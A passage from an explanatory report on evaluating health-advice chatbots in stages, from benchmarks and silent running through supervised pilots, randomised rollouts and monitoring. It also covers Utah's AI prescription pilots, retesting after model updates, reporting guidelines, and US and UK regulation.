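A hospital could measure how often this happens by adapting the Kano design. For a random sample of questions, a clinician would phone the patient, take a proper history and decide what to advise before seeing the bot's answer. The clinician would then rate the bot's original answer and the checking doctor's corrected version, without knowing which was which. If the corrected version was no better, the checking would be adding little. If both versions were often wrong because of facts that came out only on the phone, the bot would need to ask more questions before answering.

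## Combining the methods before and after release

The methods that come closest to measuring health outcomes are the slowest, and they expose patients to the chatbot's mistakes. An evaluator can start with cheap tests that harm nobody and move on only if the results are good enough. Each new stage should measure something that the earlier ones could not, and the evaluator should decide in advance which results would stop the project.

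### Writing down what a benchmark assumes

Raman and colleagues propose starting with a BenchmarkCard, a short form that records what a benchmark takes for granted. Its designers describe the test once. Anyone planning to use a chatbot then notes whether each answer would hold for their own users. One of their examples treats Bean's written cases, given directly to a model, as the benchmark:

| Question | Type of assumption | Designers' answer | Does it hold when patients use the chatbot? |
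|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Three doctors wrote them and four reviewed them | No, patients word their own questions |
| Are the examples complete? | Task | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave out or misreport facts |
| Do they have one turn or several? | Task | One | No, real conversations have several |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the user decides |
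| What does the score measure? | Outcome | How often the model is right | No, the result also depends on what users do |

Conversations are enough to check the task rows of the card, but the outcome rows need data on what users do and what happens to them.

Raman and colleagues recommend a staged procedure that follows this division. After comparing the card with the planned use, evaluators collect conversations, test the task assumptions and improve the model where its score drops. They then rank the outcome assumptions by how much each could matter and how little is known about it, and test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials. This order avoids running a year-long trial of a chatbot that can't handle ordinary messages.

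Formally, a statistical test can check a task assumption by testing whether benchmark conversations and real ones come from the same distribution. The distributions will never match exactly, and with enough messages the test will detect that patients make more typing errors, even if these don't affect the answers. The drop in the model's score is a better guide, and the procedure uses it in practice.

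Raman and colleagues also suggest that practitioners can safely deploy a system once the remaining gap is small enough. But the hospital needs a minimum standard as well, because a chatbot that misses a third of emergencies both on the benchmark and in real use has no gap. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the cards are untested, so nobody yet knows whether they lead to better decisions.

### One hospital chatbot, stage by stage

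Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer the questions about symptoms that patients send its nurses online, and to recommend a disposition. The limits in this table are invented. A real hospital would agree on its own limits with clinicians and patients before seeing any results.

| Stage | Number to record | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Missed emergencies out of 300, and false alarms out of 700 less urgent cases | More than 3 missed emergencies or 70 false alarms |
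| Silent running | Correct dispositions on 3,000 real messages, compared with the benchmark | A drop of more than 5 percentage points, or a missed emergency that the developers can't explain and fix |
| Supervised pilot | Dangerous answers that clinicians block, out of 1,000, and the share of planted errors they catch | More than 5 dangerous answers, or under 90% of planted errors caught |
| Randomised rollout | Difference in unplanned admissions and deaths within 14 days | A confidence interval that includes 6 or more extra per 1,000 patients |
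| Continued monitoring | Dangerous answers in a random monthly sample, and the score on stored questions | Any missed emergency, or a 2-point fall in the score, brings back full supervision |

Only the benchmark contains enough emergencies to measure how often the chatbot misses them. It should include harder versions of each case, such as one in which a woman with a brain bleed doesn't mention that her headache came on suddenly.

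In silent running, the software sends each real message to both a nurse and the chatbot, but stores the chatbot's answer without showing it to the nurse or the patient. The nurse replies as usual, so a bad answer from the chatbot can't hurt the patient. Clinicians later phone a random sample of the patients to find out what their messages left out, then judge the stored answers. This tests the chatbot on patients' own wording, but only on their opening messages, because patients never see its follow-up questions, such as how quickly a headache came on.

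Silent running also captures few emergencies. If one message in 200 concerns an emergency, 3,000 messages will contain about 15. Even if the chatbot recognised all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%, so a good result in silent running can't replace the benchmark.

The supervised pilot is the first stage that includes whole conversations. A clinician approves each reply before the patient sees it, and a researcher phones the patient the next day to ask what they understood and did. The hospital plants errors in some replies to check that clinicians are reading carefully, and the software keeps those replies from reaching patients even if a clinician approves them.

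Most hospitals would introduce the chatbot gradually, so they can choose at random who gets it first. Suppose 10,000 patients are offered the chatbot and another 10,000 are not, and that 2% of each group are admitted unexpectedly or die within 14 days. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 fewer to 4 more per 1,000 patients, which would rule out a large increase in harm but not a small one. The comparison should include everyone who was offered the chatbot, whether or not they used it. Clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in should also review the admissions, because a chatbot that correctly sends people to hospital could raise the number of admissions.

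After release, clinicians can't read every conversation, so the hospital needs a random sample to estimate how common bad answers are, and a way to find risky conversations. Unell and colleagues retrained their predictor of rejected answers every week on the latest ratings, and its performance held up over 19 weeks. At a strict setting, users rejected 88% of the answers it flagged. Because it works before the model replies, a hospital could use it to pass some questions to a person. But it predicts dissatisfaction, so the hospital would still need clinicians to look for harm.

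### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is loosening supervision of a real service in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software issues initial acne prescriptions to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The software then chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Rules called hard stops prevent it from prescribing in certain cases, such as pregnancy or severe acne.

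ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

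The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same pattern of review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports one physician at first, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The state's version is probably right, since the state must approve each move to lighter review.

To move on, the software needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops and no serious adverse events. If the agreement target applies to 100 prescriptions, chance has a large effect on whether the software passes:

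| True rate of agreement | Chance that physicians agree with at least 95 of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

The test would usually stop software whose prescriptions physicians reject one time in ten, but it is much less reliable at distinguishing a 93% agreement rate from a 96% one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. Software with a true rate of exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five. The state also mentions "hundreds of cases" as a condition for moving to the next stage. That is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients, but the larger sample would make a better test. With 500 cases, software with a true rate of 93% would pass only about one time in twenty.

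Like CataractBot's approval rate, the 95% target is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. Two physicians independently judge each of the first 100 cases, so Utah could publish their agreement rate.

By the rule of three, seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and seeing none in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. But acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so even software that chose badly would probably pass. The software is more likely to fail by mistaking another skin condition for acne or by prescribing to someone who hasn't mentioned that she is pregnant, which two physicians reading the same questionnaire wouldn't know either. None of the three targets covers whether the patient's acne improves.

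The monthly sample is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reads 100. If a software update makes one prescription in 200 wrong, about five patients a month are affected. The sample has a 39% chance of including at least one of these prescriptions in the first month and a 78% chance over three months. Some faults would be found sooner because they cause side effects, and physicians review every such case, but a cream that doesn't work might never attract attention.

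Under the state's rules, the company must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then resume checking every prescription before it goes out.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the mix of cases matters as much as their number. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. It could originally move to lighter review after 250 renewals in total. Some of Utah's renewal pilots cover about 200 drugs, so 250 renewals might include very few for a rarely used but dangerous drug. The state now requires 250 renewals within each group of drugs. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

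The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months of use. Doctronic rated the cases where its software and clinicians disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Slides from the State of Utah add that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. But the state had little evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Utah's medical board wanted the pilot suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) points out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer on immediate safety, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence will be strong enough when the reviews stop.

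### When the model changes

A randomised trial often takes a year or more from planning to publication, and developers release new models every few months. Hospitals therefore have to decide whether a result for an old model applies to its replacement.

Some trial results can reasonably be carried over to a newer model. Many depend mainly on people and working routines, such as whether clinicians write their notes before the patient leaves, or how many older patients are willing to type. A new model won't change these much. Newer models also tend to know more medicine, and requiring a new trial for every update would leave hospitals with either outdated models or no usable evidence.

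A new model that is better on average than the old one can still be worse at something important. It might write longer answers that patients don't finish, or answer questions that the old one refused. People may also trust it more and stop checking what it tells them. A failed trial of the old model also doesn't prove that the new one would fail, particularly if the old one gave poor advice.

The division between task and outcome assumptions helps the hospital decide which evidence it can reuse after an update. It should repeat the tests of the answers for every new model, because the answers have changed and the tests are cheap. It can reuse more of its evidence about patients' behaviour, as long as the new answers are similar in length, tone and recommendations. If the update changes the chatbot's purpose, its users or the amount of supervision, the old trial is a poor guide.

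Stored questions make the repeat tests cheap. The hospital keeps, say, 2,000 messages from silent running, with patients' permission and with dispositions that clinicians have agreed on. It then gives the same messages to both models. An invented result might look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,840 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 60 |

The new model gets 95.5% of the messages right and the old one 93.5%. Only the new model got 70 messages right, and only the old model got 30 right. A split that uneven is unlikely to be chance, so the new model is almost certainly better overall on these messages. But clinicians should read the 30 messages that only the old model got right. If five of them were emergencies, the hospital should not switch yet.

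Running all 2,000 messages five times, to allow for random variation in the answers, would cost about $33 at the Rwandan study's price of a third of a cent per model answer. A program can compare the recommended disposition with the stored one, so clinicians need to read only the disagreements and a small random sample. The hospital should also repeat the test regularly even when it has made no changes itself, in case the supplier has made some.

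Stored conversations are less useful for testing a new model after the first turn, because the patient was replying to the old model. If the new one asks a different question, the log contains no answer to it. The hospital should also add new messages to the collection as patients' questions change, and keep it private so that it doesn't end up in training data. If the new model does well on the stored messages, a few weeks of supervised use would show how it handles whole conversations.

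Trials can also be designed to allow for model updates. A hospital could keep a small, randomly chosen group on usual care and compare it with chatbot users for as long as the chatbot runs, recording the date of every model change. The trial would then measure the effect of the chatbot as the hospital runs it, including updates. It would need many patients to distinguish one version from the next, and keeping a group on usual care would become hard to justify if the chatbot proved clearly better.

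### What researchers should report

Combining these methods works only if readers can tell which system each study tested. Three guidelines list what researchers should report, each for a different kind of study.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of an LLM for a healthcare task | Training data and their dates, prompts, and how people judged the output |
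| CHART (2025) | Tests of chatbots that give health advice | Model name and version, dates and wording of the questions, and the definition of a good answer |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use of AI decision support in real care | How users worked with the system, errors and harms, and changes made during the study |

DECIDE-AI is older than today's chatbots, but it suits the supervised pilot well. Its reporting items include the timing of each change to the system, which is directly relevant when the model is replaced. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are better suited to the benchmark and silent running. All three make a study easier to judge and repeat, but none sets a pass mark, so a study could follow every item and still report on a dangerous chatbot.

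### What regulators require

In the United States and Britain, the maker's stated purpose largely determines whether software counts as a medical device. OpenAI says its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment, and that statement matters legally even though people use the feature for both.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for its advice themselves. The FDA kept the exemption limited to software for health professionals when it revised its guidance in January 2026, so software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment advice doesn't qualify. For devices that need authorisation, makers can submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without applying again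 each time. A set of stored questions with fixed limits would fit well into such a plan.

State pilots don't replace federal review. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that Utah can waive only its own laws. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had cleared it before the pilot began. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves the company responsible for any federal permission it needs and says that the state does not endorse the product. Utah requires monthly safety summaries and outside audits. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office also asks companies for quarterly public reports that give the current phase and the date of each change.

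In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. Since June 2025, makers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after release, including a 15-day limit for reporting most types of serious incident. NHS safety standards require suppliers and hospitals to keep a record of possible hazards and what they have done about each. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

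Neither country requires a randomised trial for every medical device. A hospital may therefore be able to buy a chatbot legally with no evidence that it improves patients' health. The hospital would then have to run the later stages itself or ask the supplier to pay for them.
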